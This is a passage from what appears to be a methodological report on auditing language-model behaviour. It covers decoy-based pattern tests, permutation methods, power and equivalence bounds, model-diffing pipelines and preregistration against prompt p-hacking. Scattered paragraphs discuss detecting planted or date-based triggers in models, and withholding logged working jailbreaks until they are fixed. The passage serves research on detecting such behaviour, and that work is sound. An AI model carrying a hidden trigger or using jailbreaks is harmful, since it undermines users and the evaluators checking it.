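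The other two audits used public benchmarks. MuSiQue has questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents.

| Audit | Questions | Errors | Properties | Decoys | Confirmed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled test | 160 | 58 | 10 | 200 | 6 |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 66 | 7 | 100 | 0 |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 59 | 41 | 100 | 0 |

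Five of the six confirmed patterns involve the long chain, alone or in combination, so they are closer to one finding than to five. In the sixth, the model made fewer errors when the answer was near the end of the tables.

The result also depended somewhat on the split. When the developers split the same 160 answers in 200 different ways, JANUS confirmed the long-chain pattern every time but the late-answer pattern only 144 times. It confirmed no pattern in 197 of 200 splits for MuSiQue and 194 of 200 for LongBench v2.

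SliceLine, a tool that searches for the combinations of properties with the highest error rates, found groups with strikingly high error rates in all three audits. On LongBench v2, one combination had an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall. A search for the worst group should find gaps like this even if none of the properties is related to errors.

A simplified version of JANUS, which used the 95th percentile of the decoys as its threshold, shows what each step contributes. On LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least 10 points on the discovery set. Only one, at 36 points, exceeded the decoy threshold, and its difference fell to 5 points on the holdout set. In the controlled test, by contrast, the average difference for the six surviving patterns fell only from 46 points to 34.

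### False patterns when nothing is there

The developers also ran simulations with no real patterns. On LongBench v2, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of these simulations, compared with 1.4% for the Benjamini-Hochberg rule followed by the same holdout check.

The small number of decoys probably explains much of this. If one real property beats all 100 decoys, the estimated false share is 0, so the property passes the first stage. If the 41 real properties are unrelated and none of them matters, the highest of the 141 scores belongs to a real property with probability 41/141, or 29%. The holdout check rejects most of these, since a chance result would have to repeat in the same direction and reach the minimum. With 1,000 decoys, the chance of passing the first stage would fall to about 11%, close to the target.

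Adding 1 to the decoy count would also help. The estimate for a lone property that beats all 100 decoys would rise from 0 to 0.41, so the property would fail. But a lone real pattern would also fail unless the evaluator used at least 410 decoys.

### Exact permutation tests and max-T

An evaluator can use an exact permutation test to calculate what shuffling would produce, without generating decoys. Suppose a model gets 8 of 20 questions wrong, and 7 of those errors are among the 10 questions that have some property. There are 125,970 ways to place 8 errors among 20 questions, and 1,245 of them put at least 7 in that group. Counting equally extreme results in the other direction, the p-value is 2 × 1,245 / 125,970, or about 0.02. After running the test for every property, the evaluator can apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the p-values.

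The max-T method handles all the properties together and limits the family-wise error rate:

1. Shuffle the errors across the questions, leaving every property where it is.
2. Calculate the difference for every property, divide each by its standard error, and record the largest.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the real patterns that exceed the value reached by only 5% of the recorded maxima.

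The Reality Check also compares the best result with the best results from resampled data. Max-T shuffles only the errors, so overlapping properties, such as the long chain and its combinations, still overlap in every shuffle. JANUS shuffles each property separately, which destroys the overlap.

Max-T is a form of the Westfall-Young method. According to *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015), the usual justification for the method assumes subset pivotality, which roughly means that real effects in some properties don't change the distribution of chance results in the others. The same paper says the method can require a lot of computing, but that is hardly a concern with 41 properties. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) compares the method's threshold with the one an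 oracle would choose if it knew which hypotheses were null.

Decoys showed no advantage over these methods in the JANUS experiments. With the same holdout check, the standard tests confirmed two to six patterns in the controlled test, depending on the standard test used and its threshold, and none on either benchmark. This is not surprising, because decoys randomly sample a distribution that the exact test calculates in full. The sampling adds noise but no information. Decoys make more sense in mass spectrometry, where valid p-values for individual matches can be hard to obtain.

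JANUS pools the decoys even though it compares raw differences, which causes a further problem. On LongBench v2, some properties applied to only three of the 55 discovery questions. With an error rate near 50%, the difference for such a property has a standard error of about 30 points, compared with 13 for a property that divides the questions evenly. Decoys of rare properties can therefore raise the threshold for all the others, and a rare property can pass by luck. Both standard tests account for group size.

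### How large a difference has to be

JANUS missed most effects of moderate size. In simulations with a true difference of 5 to 15 percentage points, it confirmed the pattern less than 10% of the time. Its power reached about 80% only with differences of 36 to 47 points. For detection at that rate, a model that failed 40% of ordinary questions would have to fail more than three quarters of those with the property.

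On LongBench v2, a property needed a measured difference of 32 points to pass the simplified version of JANUS. If a property divides the 57 discovery questions evenly, its measured difference has a standard error of about 13 points. A property with a true difference of 10 points would therefore pass only if sampling error added at least 22 points, which happens about 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true difference of about 43 points, or 0.84 standard errors above the threshold.

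The holdout check reduces power further. The JANUS developers give an approximate formula for the number of holdout questions:

n ≈ z² / (δ − c)² × [ (p + δ)(1 − p − δ) / π + p(1 − p) / (1 − π) ]

Here p is the error rate without the property, δ is the true difference, c is the minimum, and π is the share of questions with the property. For 80% power, z is 0.84. With p = 0.40, δ = 0.15, c = 0.10 and π = 0.5, the holdout set needs about 280 questions. If one question in ten has the property, it needs about 780.

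The choice of minimum matters as much as the number of questions. If the minimum equals the true difference, the pattern fails the holdout check about half the time, however many questions there are. If the minimum is larger than the true difference, adding questions makes confirmation less likely. An evaluator who cares about 5-point effects therefore can't use a 10-point minimum.

She would need about 1,200 questions to detect a 15-point difference with 80% power through both stages. This assumes a 10-point minimum, a property that applies to half the questions, and a decoy threshold consistent with the noise. LongBench v2 has 503 questions, and only 115 met the audit's limits on length and format.

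### What a null audit can claim

The LongBench v2 result therefore means none of the 41 listed properties is likely to have had a very large effect on Haiku 4.5's errors. There could still be several differences of 15 points, and the result does not cover properties that were not on the list.

An evaluator can make this more precise by reporting which effects her data exclude. An equivalence test checks whether an effect lies within a margin on either side of zero. It does this with two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) turns the test around and reports the smallest margin that the data support. For a difference between two error rates, that is

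bound = size of the measured difference + 1.645 × standard error

Suppose half of the 115 LongBench v2 questions have some property, and the measured difference is 4 points. The standard error is about 9.3 points, so the upper bound is 4 + 1.645 × 9.3, or about 19 points. For the bounds to hold for all 41 properties at once, Bonferroni's rule replaces 1.645 with 3.03, which raises the bound to 32 points.

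*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that a bound calculated from the data rules out some effects but doesn't establish that the remaining ones are too small to matter. To establish that, the evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as too small. The paper also reports the smallest effect that each test could detect with 80% power.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined whether position affected Qwen3-4B's results on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user. With free-form answers to 196 items, the effect was within a 4.5-point margin that the researchers had set beforehand, and they call this a confirmed null. With multiple-choice answers, the bound on the effect was 15.2 points, so they call the question unresolved. Calling both results "not significant" would have hidden this difference.

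How informative a null result is can depend on the setting. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) found no significant benefit from prompting AI agents in markets to think strategically. On very hard problems, the smallest detectable effect was 0.36, about half the typical error of 0.69. On hard problems, it was 0.38, larger than the typical error of 0.28, so the test could have missed even a prompt that eliminated all error.

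*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out rules for auditing other people's claims that compressing a model makes no difference. If the evaluation had too few questions to support equivalence within 2 points, or within the margin stated in the claim, auditors label the claim "underpowered for its own assertion". They may not call it false, because a small sample isn't evidence of a difference either.

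### Looking for side effects of a change

JANUS can test only properties that someone has listed. The May 2026 pipeline from *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* instead uses one language model to propose patterns and another to check them by rating answers to held-out prompts. The researchers used it to compare models before and after a change, such as additional training. They grouped the prompts by topic and tested one proposed difference per group.

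If the proposed difference is real, the ratings should separate the two models. The researchers measure this with the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the first model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the second. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings separate the models no better than chance. They test each difference with a Mann-Whitney test and use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate at 5% within each collection of prompts.

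In a test with known answers, the researchers told a Gemini model to respond like someone with a particular trait, such as an interest in music, and compared it with the same model without that instruction. They tested each of 36 traits four times. In every run, at least one validated difference matched the trait, even though they counted only prompts about other topics. On average, 65% of the topics produced a match. For opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to, the figure was 10%.

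Nearly all the other proposals passed validation too, with an average AUC of 0.90. A validated description therefore helps tell the models apart, but it may miss the main difference, and parts of it may be wrong.

The researchers then studied three real changes. Reasoning distillation trained a Llama model on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing altered ten facts in another Llama model. Unlearning was meant to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from a third Llama model. The table shows how many differences passed, averaged over three runs.

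| Change | Persona prompts (of 135) | BOLD prompts (of 50) | TruthfulQA prompts (of 15) | Ratings per difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 120 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 200 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 400 |

Knowledge editing had the most unexpected effects. The edited model kept writing about politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one edit had inserted Tirana, Albania's capital, as an answer. On a standard yes/no test of the Persona statements, the model's probability of agreeing changed by only about 0.015 on average.

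Finding no differences for the unlearning model is more informative than the null results from JANUS. With 400 ratings, the test would have 80% power to detect an AUC of about 0.62, even at a Bonferroni threshold for 135 tests. The researchers take this result as a sign that the pipeline doesn't invent differences. But the same model did differ on BOLD, where prompts ask it to complete sentences from Wikipedia. It left more blanks and made more factual errors, though none of the validated differences mentioned Harry Potter. Finding no differences on one set of prompts therefore doesn't rule them out on another.

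The count also depends on which model does the rating. With two other raters, the average number of validated differences per collection fell from 29.3 to 14.0 and 16.7 for knowledge editing, and from 3.3 to less than 1 for unlearning.

The AUC is poor at detecting rare behaviors, which matters in a search for triggers. Suppose 5% of the changed model's answers contain something that the original never writes, and ratings of all the other answers vary at random. The AUC is then only 0.525, less than one standard error from chance with 400 ratings. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) separately measures how often a proposed difference appears in held-out pairs of answers and how often it points to the right model when it does. In 200 pairs, the rare behavior would appear about 10 times and point to the right model every time. Random guessing would get all 10 right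 about once in a thousand tries.

### Why the split must be by prompt

The researchers put all answers to a prompt on the same side of the split, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. Suppose the edited model mentions Albania only when answering one question. If some of those answers were used to propose differences and others to test them, the proposal "mentions Albania more often" could pass even though it holds only for that question.

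The same applies to an evaluator with 50 answers to each of 20 prompts. Suppose a date line raises the rate of some behavior on certain prompts and lowers it on others, with a standard deviation of 10 points and an average of zero across all possible prompts. On her 20 prompts, the average shift will typically be about 2 points from zero by chance. If she holds out half of the answers to every prompt, the holdout set will contain the same shift, and collecting more answers to those prompts will only confirm it. If she holds out ten prompts instead, their average shift will be independent of the one she found on the other ten.

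However, splitting by prompt doesn't make repeated answers to the same question independent. The researchers divided TruthfulQA's 817 questions into 15 groups of about 54, so to get 400 ratings per difference, they had to use each test question more than seven times on average. The p-values for that collection therefore apply more to those questions than to others like them. JANUS avoids this problem by using one answer per question.

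## Preregistration when a model can be queried at any time

A holdout set protects against chance findings only if the evaluator uses it once. If she checks ten patterns on it and reports the one that passes, the holdout set has become part of the search, and readers can't tell. Psychologists and medical researchers deal with this problem through preregistration, which works less well for language models because an evaluator can run an experiment in minutes without leaving a public trace.

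### How far model and prompt choices change conclusions

The largest measurement of this problem comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed an effect that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

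A single plausible combination of model and prompt gave the wrong conclusion 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Labels assigned at random did only slightly worse than the smallest models, at 53%. GPT-4o's labels showed an effect in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Multiple testing can't explain that figure because it is an average over single combinations. GPT-4o probably made different mistakes in the two groups of texts, which showed up in the test as a real difference. Some of these effects may also be real ones that the human labels narrowly failed to show.

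Someone who wanted to find a false effect or hide a real one could nearly always do so. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination produced a significant one. Where there was an effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. The 94.4% is less surprising given that each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, since 90 independent tests of a true null would produce at least one significant result 99% of the time. But even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false effect for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no effect.

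Human labels were the best remedy. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, and adding uncorrected model labels raised it to 30–38%. Statistical corrections that estimate the model's errors from a human-labeled sample could lower the rate to about 5%, but they increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labeled sample reduced the overall error rate by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Prompt style made little difference on average.

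### From labeling to behavior

These error rates don't apply directly to research on triggers. Models that label manifestos should all reach the same right answer, so if they disagree, some of them are wrong. In trigger research the model itself is the subject, so an effect that appears in DeepSeek-R1 but not in GPT-4o may be a real property of DeepSeek-R1.

The findings do apply to scoring answers, which is a labeling task. Evaluators often use a second model to judge whether an answer is a refusal or contains vulnerable code. If the judge makes different mistakes in the two contexts, it can create a false context effect or hide a real one. A small human-scored sample would reveal a large error of this kind, but it can't replace the judge when the context effect is small. With 100 human-scored answers per context, an evaluator would usually miss even a rise as large as the one CrowdStrike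 reported for Tibet.

Searching is also easy in work closer to the study of model behavior. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate* (2025) describes having a model answer survey questions as if it were a person. The researchers tried 66 configurations and compared the relationships between the model's answers with those in real survey data. Among the configurations with usable output, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Depending on the configuration chosen, a researcher could report that the model imitated human respondents poorly or well.

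### Registering an experiment that has already run

Preregistration protects a study of human subjects because the data don't exist when the researchers commit to a plan. But with a public model, an evaluator can try 40 wordings in an afternoon, register the one that worked, run it again and report a successful preregistered test. If she reuses the same prompts, the second run will also benefit from any luck in how they were chosen.

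Vaccaro cites the economist John Horton and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". She replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can search more widely. She adds that preregistration of meta-analyses is now widely endorsed, even though anyone can reanalyze published studies for almost nothing. She proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, which wouldn't prevent a dishonest researcher from lying but would put the lie on record.

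Recent studies differ in how much their records can prove. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) saved its predictions with time stamps and hashes (short codes that change if anyone edits the file), but describes these as "local records, not a third-party registry", so readers have to trust the researchers' own dates. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) registered its fourth study with OSF, an outside registry that fixes the date independently. The researchers had also agreed that any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only", and they applied this rule when a deviation occurred.

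A third-party timestamp shows when the plan existed, but not that nobody had already run the experiment. Holding out test data helps if the researchers leave it alone. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) recorded 13 expected outcomes before scoring any predictions on the test data, then evaluated that data once. Nine of the 13 came out exactly as specified.

### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, proposed in June 2026 that researchers commit to a model nobody can query yet:

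1. Develop the procedure on current models until it is final.
2. Register the whole procedure, with rules for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

The eligibility rules must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. They can name model families, set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and specify what happens if a company releases a new family. The registration also needs a rule for abandoning a model that gives too many invalid answers, so that the researcher can't reject a model because she dislikes its results.

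Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect, using 20 models from four companies and 11 configurations of prompts and settings. In one task, the models judged whether an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. In the other, they used 100 pairs of food diaries to judge on which of two consecutive days a person had eaten fewer calories. The last row of the table comes from counting the results they published for each model and configuration.

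| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in about 50% |
| Counted as a false effect | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False effects found | 23 | 44 |
| Absent in the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| False effects as a share of all valid results | 12% | 24% |

For the food diaries, a configuration that produced a false effect in one model produced one in the next model 27% of the time, only slightly above the 24% rate for all configurations. Most of these effects were probably luck, since a model choosing days at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. For the peer reviews, these rates were 26% and 12%, so some configurations pushed several models in the same direction. Asking about ten reviews at once produced false effects in three successive models.

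The test provides less evidence about false findings that are statistically significant. For the diaries, a result would need a rate of about 59% to be significant, and only two of the 184 valid results reached it. Neither recurred in the next model. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, and they found that the protection also held at most other thresholds.

They also followed their own procedure, registering it on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced false effects in the previous model, GPT-5.4, six did not produce them in Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false effects blocked runs from about 49% to 97%.

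Waiting for a new model without registering a configuration would not have been enough, because four other configurations produced false effects in Grok 4.20 and a researcher could have reported one of those instead. Registering many configurations in private and publishing only the successful one would also defeat the procedure. Five independent registrations, each with a 27% chance of carrying over, would give a 79% chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo.

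Early access leaves another gap. An evaluator who tests a model for its developer before release could search it for triggers then, so she would have to register before her access begins.

### Delay and triggers that disappear

A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5 days for the next model. The wait is longer for someone studying one company's models. Google's last two releases in the study, for example, were 89 days apart. The delay matters if people are already using a model that may have a dangerous trigger. In that case, an evaluator could warn the developer immediately, label the finding exploratory, and register a confirmatory test for later.

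A more serious difficulty is that the next model may not have the trigger. Thomas and colleagues found that their procedure detected real effects about as often as a second measurement on the same model did. But they created those effects by changing which food diaries were in the sample, so any competent model should have found them. A trigger is a property of the model itself: Kumar's planted trigger exists only in the model he trained, and the dates that made Llama models fail depended partly on a knowledge cutoff stated in the Llama system prompt.

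Suppose an evaluator thinks a trigger has a 50% chance of being real and, if real, a 30% chance of being present in the next model. Her test on that model has power 0.8 and a 5% false-positive rate. A significant result would raise the probability that the original trigger was real to about 85%. A null result would lower it only to about 43%, so it would be weak evidence against the original finding.

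To confirm a trigger in one particular model, a researcher needs something that doesn't exist when she registers, such as prompts that another team writes later. She could also register a large bank of prompts and let a later public lottery draw determine which ones she uses. The draw stops her from choosing favorable prompts, but if she owns the bank, she could have tested all of it in advance, so prompts from another team are safer.

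### A list of choices to fix

Vaccaro's template, which is for experiments on existing models, requires researchers to state the following choices before they collect data. The right-hand column gives examples of how each choice could distort a search for triggers.

| Choice | What to register | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, access date, and any compression of an open model | Reporting only the model that reacts |
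| Prompt | Full text, including the system prompt and examples | Rewording a trigger until it works |
| Sampling | Temperature, random seeds, and limits on length and time | Allowing longer answers in one context |
| Retries | When to ask again, and how to count refusals | Asking again after refusals, which hides a trigger that causes them |
| Parsing | Rules for turning text into a score, including any judge's prompt and version | Scoring an objection to a strange date as a wrong answer |
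| Metric | Main outcome, statistical test and decision rule | Switching from refusals to answer length |

The template also allows staged plans. A researcher can register that she will use easier questions if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, as long as she does so before running the pilot. Exploratory work is acceptable if she labels it exploratory.

Published papers often leave out these details. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 27 papers from leading journals that used language models as measuring instruments. Only four reported how the researchers turned the models' text into numbers or categories. One team asked repeatedly until the model gave a number, and another discarded texts that set off a content filter.

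The criteria also need precise wording. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes registering both the prompts and the scripts that judge the answers, because criteria in ordinary language are easy to reword later. The study's software also stops if the provider returns a different model version from the registered one.

### One combination or many

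Fixing a single combination gives a clean test, but the result may hold only for that combination. Vaccaro's alternative is to register a set of combinations and the method for summarizing their results, then report every result. Unlike in a search, the researcher can't drop the combinations that fail.

Choosing which models to report after testing them makes a spurious finding much more likely, even with only a few models. Suppose a phrase has no effect, and each model's score is equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. If a researcher registers three models and predicts a rise, all three will rise 12.5% of the time. If she instead tests six and reports any three that rose, at least three will rise 66% of the time.

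The rule for summarizing results determines how many comparisons a researcher must correct for. With 12 wordings, three models and two temperatures, a claim that the phrase works in at least one combination requires a correction for all 72, while a claim about the average effect requires only one test. How well that average generalizes depends on the wordings tested. If the effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over 12 wordings has a standard error of at least 2.9 points, however many answers she collects for each.

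Sampling noise alone would put the extremes of Vaccaro's 2,430 anchoring estimates far apart, so a wide spread of results isn't enough to show that the choices matter. To separate noise from real variation, a researcher can repeat some combinations of choices exactly and compare the spread between repeats with the spread between combinations.

Thomas and colleagues criticize robustness checks because researchers can choose which ones to run and report. Registering the full set answers most of this criticism, although researchers could still run the checks privately before registering them. Publishing the code lets others repeat the reported experiment but doesn't reveal any private runs that came before it.

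### Results that nobody publishes

Registering every published experiment would still leave out the experiments that nobody wrote up. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of standard papers had positive results, against 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results are known. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, so publication bias may not explain the whole gap.

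No one appears to have measured how often null context effects in language models go unpublished. The estimate of 10 to 15% for stock signals doesn't transfer, because it depends on how large the true effects are compared with the noise. The nearest measurements concern other questions:

- **Persuasion.** *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined 12 studies. One test suggested that small studies reported different effects from large ones (p = 0.018), which can be a sign of missing results, but a second method found no missing studies. Twelve varied studies are too few to settle it.
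- **Leaderboards.** *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average.
- **Model design.** *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) corrects for the tendency of noisy results to look large, but describes designs that nobody trained or reported as "inherently unobservable".

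If researchers logged every context they tried, readers could count the missing results. For each context, the log should record the full prompt and its baseline (including any date the software adds), the model version, time, settings, number of prompts and answers, scoring rule and result. It should also include pilots, as well as planned tests that were never run. Readers could then correct for the real number of tests or estimate how far to shrink the largest effects. Kosch and Feger similarly want researchers to document how they arrived at their final prompt.

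*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows that such a record can be short. Its table of registered experiments gives the date and outcome of each, including a null result, an unsupported hypothesis and a test that the researchers never ran. Such records are still uncommon enough that Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues don't require them in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They developed the checklist with a panel of experts, and none of its 14 items covers how many prompts the researchers tried.

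A shared format for part of the log already exists. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public repository that records who ran an evaluation, the model, the settings, the metric and, optionally, every answer. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results. Contributors can't overwrite accepted records, so conflicting results remain visible. The repository keeps both published scores for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because the testers used different software. But it contains only results that people submit or copy from public sources, so null results that nobody shares are still missing.

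Who holds the log affects how far readers can trust it. An evaluator can keep the most detailed record, but she can also delete entries. An outside registry can timestamp entries and prevent later edits, but it can't detect a test she never entered. The company running a commercial model could count every query from her account, but it has an interest in what she reports, and she may not want to reveal her tests to it. No outsider can count her runs of an open model on her own computer. If the log contains working jailbreaks or dangerous triggers, the registry could publish the number of tests immediately and withhold the prompts until the developer has fixed the problem.
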